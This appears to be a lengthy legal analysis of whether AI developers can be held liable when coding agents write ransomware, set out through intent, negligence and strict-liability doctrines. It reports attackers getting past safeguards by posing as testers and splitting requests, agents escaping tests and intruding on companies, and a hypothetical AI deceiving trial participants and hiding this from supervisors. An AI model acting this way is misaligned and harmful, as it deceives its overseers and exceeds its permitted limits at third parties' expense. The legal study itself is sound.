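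Two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same principles to guns in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico had sued seven American manufacturers over guns that reached drug cartels. A federal statute bars most suits against gun companies over crimes that other people commit, so Mexico had to show that the manufacturers had themselves knowingly broken a gun law. It argued that they had aided illegal sales by supplying dealers they knew were dishonest, failing to control their distributors, and designing and marketing guns that appealed to cartels.

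The justices unanimously rejected Mexico's claim. The manufacturers sold to wholesalers, who sold to dealers, and Mexico had not named the dishonest dealers or shown that the manufacturers knew who they were. The Court doubted that supplying known offenders on ordinary terms could ever be enough to make the manufacturers liable. It also found that guns with Spanish names or "military style" designs appeal to many law-abiding buyers.

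The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reprints Justice Kagan's comparison with *Direct Sales*, a 1943 case in which a drug company did join in a customer's crime. The company sold morphine by post to a small-town doctor. An average physician needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, but this one bought 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. The company gave him discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, although the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it.

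The gun decision gives AI developers only limited protection. The Court considered only aiding and abetting, because the federal statute bars ordinary negligence suits against gun companies. That statute does not cover software, so a malware victim who cannot prove intent can still try to prove negligence.

### Cox and the known offender

The most favourable decision for developers came in March 2026. Music companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve subscribers it knew were repeat infringers. Cox had received more than 160,000 infringement notices, and a jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court reversed the verdict and held that this kind of liability requires intent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). A plaintiff can prove intent only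 by showing that the provider induced the infringement or tailored its service to it. Cox had done neither, since internet access has many lawful uses and Cox had discouraged infringement.

The decision applies whether a company knows that particular people will infringe or knows only the statistics. The Supreme Court rejected the appeals court's reasoning, which had upheld the verdict because Cox kept supplying access to specific subscribers while knowing that they would infringe. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox had not intended to help infringers. But the two justices complained that the majority "needlessly curtails secondary liability", according to Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026). They would have left room for ordinary aiding and abetting claims in copyright cases.

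The Congressional Research Service expects *Cox* to make it harder to hold AI companies liable for users' copyright infringement. Mann, in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, can imagine lawyers citing the case in disputes about AI that goes wrong, since nobody designed the AI to do so. But *Cox* interprets copyright law, so a court in a malware case could decide that it does not apply.

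The majority's observation that Congress usually creates secondary liability expressly could still hurt malware victims. The CFAA's civil provision mentions only "the violator", whereas the terrorism statute in *Taamneh* expressly covers people who aid an attack. A hospital would therefore be wise to base an aiding claim on state law as well.

### Evidence that would count against a coding agent

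The easiest people to hold liable are those who openly sell AI tools for crime. In July 2023, sellers advertised a chatbot called FraudGPT on criminal forums and Telegram for $200 a month, promising that it could write phishing messages and malware. An advertisement like that is the inducement that was missing in *Sony*, and prosecutors have used the same kind of evidence against the makers of remote access tools.

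These sellers often have no model of their own. In 2025, the security company Cato Networks found that two products called WormGPT, another criminal brand, ran on xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral. Under the intent rule, the sellers are liable because they wanted criminal customers, but xAI and Mistral are not liable unless they knew about the sellers and encouraged them.

Suggestive marketing is harder to judge. A company might call its agent "uncensored" or boast that it never refuses a request. This appeals to criminals, but also to security testers who are tired of refusals, and after *Smith & Wesson* a product's appeal to both groups proves little. Internal messages would be much stronger evidence. If an executive wrote that a rival had banned thousands of hackers and that the company should win them over, the case would look like *Grokster*.

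The design of the product also matters. A model trained to write ransomware and evade antivirus software, then stripped of most other abilities, would be tailored to crime. A general model with weak safeguards still has lawful uses. Under *Grokster*, its weak safeguards would strengthen other evidence of intent but would not prove intent on their own.

The evidence is hardest to assess when the developer knows who the offender is. Suppose its investigators identify a customer who is building ransomware, and the company does nothing. *Cox* and *Taamneh* both favour the developer, because the customer gets the same service as everyone else. If the company also offers the customer a volume discount or assigns an engineer to make the program run faster, it starts to resemble the drug company in *Direct Sales*. For conduct between these two examples, the result may depend on whether a hosted agent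 is like the products in these cases.

### Whether a hosted agent is like a tool the maker has sold

The defendants in these cases mostly could not see, or did not look at, what each customer was doing. Sony's contact with a buyer ended at the sale. Grokster's users exchanged files directly, without a central server. Gun manufacturers are two steps away from the dealer. Developers of open-weight models fit this pattern well.

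A rule that requires intent or encouragement fits hosted agents badly, because the developer's own computers process every request. In *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court emphasised that the platforms appeared to transmit most content without inspecting it. When a hosted agent writes ransomware to order, the developer's system creates the malware rather than just transmitting it, so the help is far more direct than anything Twitter gave ISIS. Under the Court's sliding scale, a victim should need less evidence of intent when the help is more direct.

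Developers can reply that a company doesn't know about a request just because its software processed it. YouTube's computers also processed every ISIS video. Employees don't read most conversations with a coding agent, and attackers disguise their requests, as the Chinese group that used Claude Code did. A developer may therefore provide more help than Twitter did while knowing less about the misuse, since Twitter allegedly knew that ISIS was on its platform.

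This reply is convincing until a person at the company understands what the user is doing. After that, the company is supplying each new piece of ransomware to a known criminal, which is hard to describe as a mere failure to act. *Cox* still helps the developer, because Cox also kept supplying a service. But Cox supplied a connection to the whole internet, whereas the agent would be supplying the ransomware itself. A court that followed the sliding scale could reasonably hold the developer liable, although no Supreme Court decision clearly requires it to.

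Copyright law also has a doctrine, vicarious liability, that would suit a hosted agent better. It makes a company liable, whatever it intended, if the company profits directly from infringement and could have stopped it. The infringer need not work for the company. Cox escaped vicarious liability because its subscribers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online. A developer that charges by usage earns more from a long attack than a short one, and it can cut the user off at any time. The CFAA has no equivalent doctrine.

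An agent's independence creates a different gap in liability when the user never asked for an attack. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent then sends out other agents to copy protected material on a huge scale. The user's request is too general to prove knowledge of the copying, and the developer can point to *Sony* and the system's lawful uses. Nobody has the required intent, and the agents cannot be sued because they are not legal persons. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts examine features of the AI system, including its safety design, as evidence of human fault. They wrote three weeks before *Cox*, which further strengthened the developer's position.

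### Section 230 and free speech

A developer might also claim immunity under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects websites from many lawsuits over what their users post. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that another person or company provided. If a criminal uploads ransomware to a file-hosting site, the site has a good argument for protection because the criminal provided the file.

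The argument is much weaker for code that an agent wrote. The statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as one of its providers. When a user types "write a program that encrypts these files", the model writes the program from the user's idea and perhaps some requirements. The developer could say that the model only carried out the user's instructions. That might work if the agent merely copied or reformatted malware the user had pasted in, but it does not describe an agent that designs, writes and debugs the program.

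The Supreme Court has not settled how far Section 230 immunity extends. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* describes how the Court avoided the question in *Gonzalez v. Google*, the companion case to *Taamneh*. At oral argument, Justice Gorsuch suggested that the section does not protect text generated by AI, and the two legislators who wrote it have said much the same. Section 230 offers no defence to federal criminal charges.

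The free-speech defence comes from disputes in the 1990s, when the US government restricted the export of encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech, but it withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the rehearing never took place. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs for his course. In 2000, another appeals court agreed with him that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but added that the government may have more room to regulate code because of what the code does.

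In 2001, a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. The judges accepted that the program was speech, but found that the order targeted its ability to unlock discs, not any idea it expressed.

In an even closer case from 1997, an appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed. For the motion before the court, the publisher had conceded that it intended criminals to use the book. The court held that the First Amendment does not protect a publisher who deliberately helps people commit murder.

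Free speech is therefore a poor defence against a rule that already requires intent. It would help a researcher who publishes attack code for others to study, but it would help a company much less if its agent delivered working ransomware to one customer. It is also unclear whether an AI's output is the developer's speech. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared, at that stage of the case, to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

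### California's suit over gun code

A legislature can make it unlawful to distribute dangerous code without requiring proof that the distributor wanted a crime, as California has done for guns. In the California Attorney General's *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al*, a complaint dated February 6, 2026, the state and the city of San Francisco are suing two organisations and three men over websites that offer code for 3D-printing guns and accessories. The state alleges that the sites made more than 150 designs available to anyone. Its investigators printed a pistol frame from one of the files in about 7.5 hours and assembled a working gun in another hour.

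The complaint relies on two statutes. One covers anyone who knowingly distributes gun-making code to a person in California, unless the recipient is in an exempt group such as licensed manufacturers or the police. The distributor can be liable without knowing or hoping that the recipient will break the law. The other statute, in force since January 2026, covers anyone who knowingly, wilfully or recklessly helps or promotes illegal gun-making. The state is seeking a court order to stop the defendants and up to $25,000 from each defendant per violation. If a court counted every download as a violation, 1,000 downloads could cost each defendant up to $25 million.

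These defendants might lose even under a rule that required intent. According to the state, they approved each file before release, wrote assembly instructions and sold kits of the remaining parts. One of their designs is named after an obscene slogan against gun control, and their merchandise carried the words "Print one of everything." The suit may therefore be of little use in predicting how the law would treat a neutral distributor. The state did not sue Odysee, the platform that stores the files.

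A legislature could write a similar law for malware, but the comparison is imperfect. The people behind the gun sites chose finished files and knew what was in them. A coding agent writes a new program for each user, so a developer could truthfully say that it had not knowingly distributed a particular piece of ransomware. A recklessness standard like the one in California's newer statute would reach further, perhaps to a developer that saw a serious risk and ignored it. Exemptions would also be harder to write, because the government licenses gun manufacturers but has no comparable list of security testers. A law against sharing attack code would also face a stronger free-speech challenge than an intent rule, since researchers publish such code to warn others.

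### What the hospital could recover

Under the intent rule, the hospital would probably lose its case against the developer. It could show that the user committed a wrong and that the model substantially helped by writing the ransomware. But if nobody at the developer knew about this user, the hospital could not show that the company meant to take part. The hospital would have a claim to the user's $100,000 but would get nothing from the two companies.

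The hospital might not get to see the developer's internal documents. *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* both ended on the complaint alone, before the plaintiffs could demand records from the defendants. In *Grokster*, the copyright owners won largely because of what they found in the companies' files. The hospital would have to allege specific facts about the developer's intent while the developer holds most of the evidence. A criminal investigation of the user or a whistleblower might supply those facts.

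The result could be different if the developer's safety staff had identified the user two weeks before the attack, and a sales manager had kept the account open and offered a discount because the user was spending heavily. The case would then look like *Direct Sales*, and the hospital would have a realistic chance of recovering its $50 million from a company that can pay.

Suppose instead that the small product company had advertised its agent on a criminal forum without the developer's knowledge. The product company would be liable, but if it had $2 million in assets, the hospital would recover at most $2.1 million from the company and the user combined, or 4.2 percent of the hospital's loss. Sellers who market to criminals are the easiest to hold liable under this rule, and many are small or anonymous.

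Defenders of the rule accept this result. In *Grokster*, the Supreme Court acknowledged the opposing argument that when a great many people misuse a product, suing the distributor may be the only practical way to enforce the law. But the hospital's main grievance is probably that the developer should have noticed the ransomware and stopped it, which is a claim of negligence.

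## Holding developers liable for carelessness

A negligence rule would make the developer pay if its carelessness caused the hospital's loss, even if no one at the company intended harm. The strongest argument for the rule is that it requires only reasonable precautions. A developer that takes them owes nothing, even when a clever criminal gets past them, so it doesn't need to turn away every security tester. A legislature also wouldn't have to rewrite the rule as techniques improve, as it would a statute that listed specific safeguards. If a cheap, reliable way to spot ransomware in an agent's work came into general use next year, a developer that ignored it would have to explain why.

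Ramakrishnan's 2026 article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, adds an argument about the benefits of AI that developers cannot charge for. Suppose a user asks for code that could hurt someone but probably won't. A developer that must pay for all misuse has a strong reason to refuse. If it pays only when supplying the code was unjustified, its interest is much closer to the public's. Ramakrishnan also points out that negligence covers cases where the developer sold nothing, such as the theft of a poorly guarded model.

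The hospital has to prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty and a resulting loss. It also has to prove that the loss is of a kind that courts compensate.

### Duty to a stranger

The hospital's claim does not fail merely because it never bought anything from the developer. As an essay in Lawfare explains, a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk of injury or property damage, whether or not they have a contract with it.

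The harder problem is that a criminal did the damage. Courts generally hold that nobody has to protect strangers from other people's crimes, and they are wary of making shops screen their customers. Car dealers, for example, have no duty to check that a buyer has a driving licence. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun manufacturers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns, even if the manufacturers had marketed the guns carelessly. The judges thought the manufacturers were too remote from the criminals, and they worried about how many people could sue.

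Courts make exceptions when the defendant's own conduct made the crime more likely. One is negligent entrustment, which applies to someone who hands over a dangerous object despite having reason to know the recipient will misuse it, such as a person who lends a car to a drunk friend. In 2012, a Missouri mother called a gun shop, told the staff that her daughter was severely mentally ill and begged them not to sell her a gun. They sold the daughter one anyway, and she killed her father with it the same day. The Missouri Supreme Court let the mother sue for negligent entrustment.

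In *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), the defendant had received no such warning. Liam Youens paid Docusearch, an internet investigation firm, for information about Amy Boyer, a young woman he was obsessed with. Docusearch sold him her Social Security number and her workplace address, which a subcontractor had obtained by lying to Boyer on the phone. Youens drove there, shot her dead and killed himself. New Hampshire's Supreme Court held that an investigator must take reasonable care before selling someone's personal information, because stalking and identity theft are foreseeable uses of it. The court thought this especially true when the investigator doesn't know the client or why the client wants the information.

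*Remsburg* is probably the hospital's best precedent because the developer, like Docusearch, does work to order for strangers whose purposes it doesn't know. But Docusearch's staff handled the order and knew whom the client was looking for, while a developer's software handles each request, often with no sign of who the victim will be. A judge who saw the developer as a general supplier could still follow *Hamilton*.

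### Whether chatbot makers owe a duty

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the best-known ruling on chatbots, a mother blamed a role-playing chatbot for her teenage son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss her negligence claim against the developer in May 2025. According to AI Laws, the judge held that a duty arises whenever an action creates a general and foreseeable risk of harm to others. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes the judge's finding that the companies had created such a risk by releasing the chatbot and were in a position to control it. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Unlike the son, who used the chatbot, the hospital has never used the agent.

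Suits over shootings are closer to the hospital's case, because the victims were strangers to the company. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI, sued over the April 2025 attack at Florida State University, said it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. In December 2026, OpenAI asked federal courts to dismiss suits over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that killed eight people. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI argued it does not have the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI added that ChatGPT had refused the killer's prompts more than 1,800 times.

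The hospital could avoid much of this argument by claiming that the developer's system made the malware. It could then win without showing that anyone should have called the police. This would help the hospital because a duty to warn is a duty to step in and help, which courts impose reluctantly.

A stalking case filed in San Francisco in April 2026 is more like the Missouri gun sale. In the complaint, excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a woman says that she gave OpenAI the name of a user who was generating false clinical reports about her and sending them to her family and colleagues, and that the company chose not to intervene. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a judge kept the man's account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs. The judge was ruling on an urgent request and did not decide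 whether OpenAI owed her a duty. If she wins on that point, a developer that ignores a specific warning about a hacker will have a much weaker defence.

### What reasonable care would require

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of carelessness in 1947. A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution whose cost, *B*, is less than *P* × *L*, where *P* is the probability of harm without the precaution and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose reviewing suspicious accounts by hand would cost a developer $3 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $50 million attack from 15 percent to 5 percent. The review would save 0.10 × $50 million, or $5 million a year on average, so a careful developer would pay for it. If the review cost $8 million, the developer could reasonably skip it. The cost should include the value of lawful work that the review delays or blocks, which may be considerable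 for security testers.

Nobody knows these probabilities for coding agents, so a jury would start by comparing the developer's precautions with those of other developers. OpenAI, for example, lets users verify their identity to get access for high-risk cybersecurity work. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that send queries on some topics to a less capable model. A developer that sold an equally capable agent to anonymous customers, with no comparable precaution, would need to give the jury a good explanation.

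Following industry practice is not a complete defence. In a 1932 case, Judge Learned Hand held the owner of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand thought the whole industry might be lagging. Choi (2024) applies the same principle to AI in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*. He would expect every developer to know the commonly used techniques, but not to adopt new research not yet proven in practice.

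Choi also suggests a more lenient test, borrowed from medical malpractice. A doctor who follows an established school of practice has taken enough care, even if other doctors think that school is wrong. Choi thinks this may suit AI because practices change quickly and experts disagree. A developer could then choose between, say, refusing all requests for attack code and vetting the people who ask for it, but would be liable if it did neither. The drawback is that a few companies would largely set the standard by which courts judged them.

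A developer's own safety policies can also help show whether it was careless. California and New York now require the largest developers to publish safety protocols. If a company had promised to suspend accounts that build ransomware and then left one open, the hospital would quote the promise to the jury. Courts usually accept a company's internal rules as evidence of what care was possible, but they don't treat those rules as the legal standard, because doing so would give companies a reason to promise as little as possible.

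Government guidance is of limited use in proving carelessness. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a framework for managing AI risk, but Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024) notes that it is voluntary and leaves a lot undetermined. Its principles include safety and resilience, but it leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to human judgment. A hospital would struggle to prove that a developer had breached such principles. A list of plainly unacceptable practices would help more. Fathom points to data-security suits, in which plaintiffs typically allege specific failures, such as having no firewall or ignoring a known vulnerability.

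Earlier incidents may matter most. After Anthropic reported in 2025 that attackers had posed as security testers and split an attack into innocent-looking tasks, no large developer could plausibly claim to be surprised by the method. But a successful use of the method would not always prove carelessness. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT invented accusations against him, and argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system it knew would make things up. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the Georgia court's answer that finding negligence on that basis would be strict liability. The court credited OpenAI with industry-leading efforts to reduce errors and with repeated warnings to users, according to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*.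 The defence based on warnings would not carry over to malware, because warning the user does nothing for a hospital that the malware harms. But the hospital would still have to name a precaution that the developer should have taken.

Ramakrishnan proposes that a plaintiff who shows that a model clearly malfunctioned should reach the jury without any other evidence of carelessness. A model might count as malfunctioning if it did something that would be a crime if a human did it, an idea he draws from his work with three co-authors on AI agents that follow the law. An agent that wrote ransomware for a user who openly planned to extort a hospital would probably qualify. An agent given only a few harmless-looking pieces of the program probably would not, because a human contractor could have made the same mistake.

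### What the FTC has required of software makers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, has brought cases over dual-use software since the 2000s under a law against unfair or deceptive business practices. A court could look to these cases for precautions that a regulator considered reasonable, though they are not negligence cases.

In 2008, the FTC sued CyberSpy, a Florida company that sold a program for secretly recording everything typed on a computer. CyberSpy told buyers how to disguise the program as an ordinary file, such as a photo, and email it to the victim. The FTC alleged that this was unfair and gave buyers the means to deceive people. A 2010 settlement let CyberSpy keep selling the program, but the company had to stop helping buyers disguise it and had to get the computer owner's consent before the program could run.

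Retina-X sold apps supposedly meant for monitoring the phones of children and employees. In 2019, the FTC alleged that the company had done nothing to make sure buyers used the apps lawfully, and that a hacker had twice broken into its poorly protected storage. The settlement banned the company from selling such apps unless buyers first stated a lawful purpose and the phone displayed an icon showing that the app was installed. A parent monitoring a young child could remove the icon.

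The FTC was harsher with SpyFone, whose app secretly collected people's messages and locations. In 2021, the agency banned the company and its chief executive from the surveillance business, and ordered them to delete the data and notify the people whose phones they had monitored. In December 2025, it refused the chief executive's request to lift the ban.

All three companies sold tools designed for secret use, so their cases are of little help in judging a general-purpose product. *FTC v. Neovi* (2010) is more relevant. Neovi ran a website that produced cheques on any bank account whose details a customer typed in, and it barely verified that the customer controlled the account. Over about six years, Neovi froze more than 13,000 customer accounts for fraud, but customers had already used them to draw cheques worth over $400 million. A federal appeals court held that Neovi had itself harmed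 the bank account holders, because it created and delivered the cheques while knowing how common fraud was. The FTC did not have to prove that Neovi wanted the fraud. Neovi had to give up $535,358 in revenue and verify its customers properly.

Like Neovi's service, a hosted coding agent creates the harmful item and delivers it to someone the company may not have checked. However, fraud made up a large part of Neovi's business, and attack code has many more innocent explanations than a cheque on someone else's account.

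The FTC's one major attempt to apply this reasoning to generative AI did not last. In 2024, it accused Rytr of giving customers the means to deceive the public, because its writing assistant could produce detailed product reviews from very little input. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. Rytr settled and accepted a ban on offering any service for writing reviews.

A year later, under new leadership, the FTC withdrew the ban. Its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* found that the agency's own complaint had described no violation, since the tool had legitimate uses and the complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false review. Rytr consented to the reversal, so no court tested either position. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* expects the agency to require evidence of consumer harm before it calls an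 AI product unfair.

The reversal leaves room for cases against careless suppliers. The FTC still accepts that a supplier breaks the law if it knows, or has reason to know, that a particular customer will use the product to deceive people. "Reason to know" is close to negligence, because it covers a company that ignored obvious signs. But the hospital could not bring such a case, because only the FTC can enforce this law.

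### Cause, and the criminal in between

Even if the developer was careless, the hospital must show that it would probably have escaped the attack if the developer had taken care. The developer will reply that the user would have switched to another company's agent, downloaded an open-weight model or bought a ransomware kit. The British seller who built such kits with Claude charged as little as $400 for one.

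Courts usually treat this as all or nothing. If the evidence suggests a 60 percent chance that proper safeguards would have prevented the attack, the hospital can recover its full loss, but at 40 percent it gets nothing. The hospital's case against the developer is strongest when the attacker had little skill and habitually used one product, because a capable programmer could have found another way to carry out the attack.

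The harm must also be a foreseeable result of the carelessness. Choi notes that only the general nature of the harm has to be foreseeable, so the hospital doesn't have to show that anyone could have predicted this particular ransomware. He thinks a developer has a stronger argument when someone else has retrained the model and substantially changed its behaviour, which will often help the developers of open-weight models. Each new incident makes harm easier to foresee, as Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* points out about the agents that escaped from tests and broke into other companies, including Hugging Face.

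Most judges now accept that a later crime does not protect a careless defendant if the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. Courts once tended to treat the crime as breaking the chain of causation. Under the current approach, a hotel that gives a stranger the key to a guest's room cannot blame the thief for the whole loss. Developers build safeguards against malware because criminals ask for it, so the user's crime should not end the hospital's claim. California's Assembly Bill 316 also bars a company that developed or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own.

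### Losses that are only financial

The hospital could prove all of this and still lose, because negligence law mainly protects against physical injury and property damage. A plaintiff who has lost only money, which lawyers call pure economic loss, usually cannot recover it from a careless stranger.

In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), dock workers damaged a steamboat's propeller, and the company that had chartered the boat lost the use of it during repairs. The US Supreme Court rejected the charterer's claim for its losses because the propeller belonged to someone else. Without this limit, one accident could create claims by every business that depended on the damaged property, and by the businesses that depended on those.

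A developer's liability for ransomware may depend on whether locking data counts as damaging property. Courts have disagreed about this in insurance disputes. In 2003, a federal appeals court ruled that data is not tangible property, so an insurer did not have to defend America Online against claims that the company's software had damaged customers' data. In 2020, a judge in Maryland ruled that ransomware had physically damaged an embroidery business's computer system, which still worked but ran slowly. Both courts were interpreting insurance policies, so a judge in a negligence case could follow either or neither.

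Suppose the hospital spent $10 million replacing servers and restoring records, and lost $40 million in income while it turned patients away. If the locked servers count as damaged property, the lost income is a consequence of that damage and the hospital can claim all $50 million. If the court decides that the hospital lost only information and revenue, the hospital can claim nothing, however careless the developer was. A nearby clinic that lost $1 million because it relied on the hospital's laboratory would probably get nothing either way. A patient whose stroke did more harm because the ambulance had to go elsewhere has a physical injury, so this rule would not bar the patient's claim.

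Victims have a harder case when malware copies data but leaves the computers working. Choi calls data breaches a notable exception to the rule on financial loss, and courts have allowed some of these claims. In 2018, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court let a hospital group's employees sue their employer after criminals stole their personal data. But the employer had required them to provide that data, and a retailer whose card records are stolen has no such relationship with the developer of the attacker's agent. The same year, a federal appeals court refused to make a supermarket chain compensate banks for the cost of a breach of its card records.

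Ramakrishnan thinks this gap is serious enough to require a new duty. In one of his examples, a model repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging anything, and the company spends heavily to investigate. The intrusion might violate the CFAA if a human did it, but the company would have no remedy in negligence. He proposes requiring developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that behave in ways that would be seriously unlawful for a person.

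His proposal fits an agent that attacks on its own initiative better than one that follows a criminal's instructions. He rejects a general duty to avoid enabling other people's fraud, because a programming teacher could then be sued whenever a student turned to crime. A hospital could argue that an agent that knowingly writes ransomware is more like an accomplice than a teacher. No court has adopted the proposal, so for now a victim's best option is to show damage to its computers.

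### Arguments among legal scholars

Most academic writing on AI liability has favoured other rules, as Ramakrishnan acknowledges, though much of it predates general-purpose models. Among the exceptions are Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that rules that depend on intent are a bad fit for AI systems, which have none. They would instead judge the people who design and use these systems by objective standards such as reasonable care.

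Choi likes negligence because it makes a court examine what people did when they built and tested a system. He argues that other approaches focus on the technology and let its makers distance themselves from the harm. But in *AI Malpractice* he prefers strict liability for the near term, and a reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, agrees. He also reports that decades of attempts to define reasonable software development have produced rival camps and little evidence that any method is safer. He is more hopeful about AI, because its developers are relatively few and use similar techniques.

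Some critics worry more about the lawsuits than about the rule itself. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* observes that software companies have long been hard to sue, and warns that tort liability could bring the industry's growth to a dramatic halt. Even a careful developer who is sued has to pay lawyers, and may settle a weak claim to avoid a trial. Judges can reduce this risk by dismissing whole categories of claims early, as they did for car dealers, but each such ruling leaves some victims of real carelessness without compensation.

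Ramakrishnan himself raises what may be a more serious problem. A developer that investigates how criminals could misuse its agent creates documents that a plaintiff can later show to a jury. The threat of liability may therefore discourage the research that everyone else relies on to learn about the danger. He concludes that liability needs to be combined with government rules that require developers to investigate.

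### The hospital's negligence claim

The hospital's chances depend on details that hardly mattered under the intent rule. Suppose the user openly asked for ransomware that would shut down a hospital, and the developer's software flagged the account nine times in three weeks, but nobody read the warnings. Suppose also that rival companies suspended similar accounts within days. The hospital would have good evidence of carelessness and a reasonable argument that a suspension would have stopped this user. If the court also accepted that the developer owed the hospital a duty and that locked servers are damaged property, the developer could face a large judgment.

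The amount the developer owes would depend on the state. Suppose the damages were $50 million and the jury assigned 70 percent of the fault to the user, 20 percent to the developer and 10 percent to the hospital, which had left its backups connected to its network. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the developer would owe $10 million. In a state that makes the developer cover what the user cannot pay, it could owe up to $45 million. The product company could be liable too, but it has far less money.

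Suppose instead that the user had passed an identity check, posed as a security tester and asked for the ransomware in small pieces over several weeks. Suppose also that the developer had followed good industry practice, and that its reviewers had looked at the account and found nothing wrong. The hospital would almost certainly lose a negligence suit against the developer, leaving it only its claim to the user's $100,000. It would have lost the same $50 million to ransomware that the developer's model wrote. People who think the developer should still pay want a rule that does not depend on fault.

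## Holding developers liable without proof of fault

Strict liability would make the developer pay for the damage the ransomware caused, even though it had followed good industry practice. Supporters point out that the developer profits from the risk, since it earns money from everyone who subscribes to its coding agent and knows that a few subscribers will attack somebody. The hospital had no say in the agent's release and gets nothing from those subscriptions. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a negative externality, and their usual remedy is to charge whoever creates it.

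The developer also knows far more about the danger than a hospital or a jury could. Its staff know how often the agent complies with disguised requests and what testers found before release. Under negligence, lawyers have to obtain this information from the developer so that a jury can decide whether it did enough. Under strict liability, the developer decides how much to do and pays for the harm if its precautions fail.

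Another argument is that the developer can spread the loss. Justice Roger Traynor of California made this point in a 1944 case about a waitress who cut her hand when a Coca-Cola bottle exploded. He wrote that an injury can ruin the victim, while the manufacturer can insure against it and pass the cost on to the public. A developer with 10 million paying customers could recover $50 million by charging each of them $5 more. But a hospital can also spread its losses by buying cyber insurance, so this argument is more convincing for patients than for hospital chains.

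A better reason to prefer strict liability is that it encourages developers to find new precautions. Under negligence, a developer that has adopted every known safeguard has no legal reason to look for another. If it had to pay for every attack, it would gain from any safeguard that worked, including one unknown to expert witnesses. It might also release a risky capability later, or to fewer people. Negligence law rarely covers that decision, because courts do not treat staying out of the market as a reasonable precaution.

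### Weil's proposal and near misses

The best-known proposal of this kind comes from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University. His *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) responds to Ramakrishnan and two co-authors, who wanted lawsuits only to supplement regulation. Weil thinks strict liability is easier for courts to apply than negligence because they don't have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. He also thinks liability works better than a tax for AI, because he expects people to trace many AI harms to a particular system. A tax works for carbon dioxide because each ton does about the same harm and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular factory.

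Ordinary damages cannot deter the largest disasters, because a company would go bankrupt long before it had paid for one. Weil therefore wants courts to use punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation, to charge companies for disasters that nearly happened.

In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion. Split among the hundred participants, that would give each $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

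This would matter most for malware that spreads by itself. If an agent wrote such a program and a bug stopped it after it hit a single hospital, the developer would pay for that hospital's loss and also for the risk that the program would have shut down thousands of others. For ordinary ransomware, the developer would pay only compensation, since a large developer can afford to pay for the harm the ransomware does.

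American law poses several obstacles. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of Weil's longer article, acknowledges that courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct and have never based them on injuries that did not occur. A legislature could change both rules, but the constitutional limit would be harder to overcome. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. The ratio in the drug trial is 200 to 1. At nine to one, the $2 billion would fall to $90 million.

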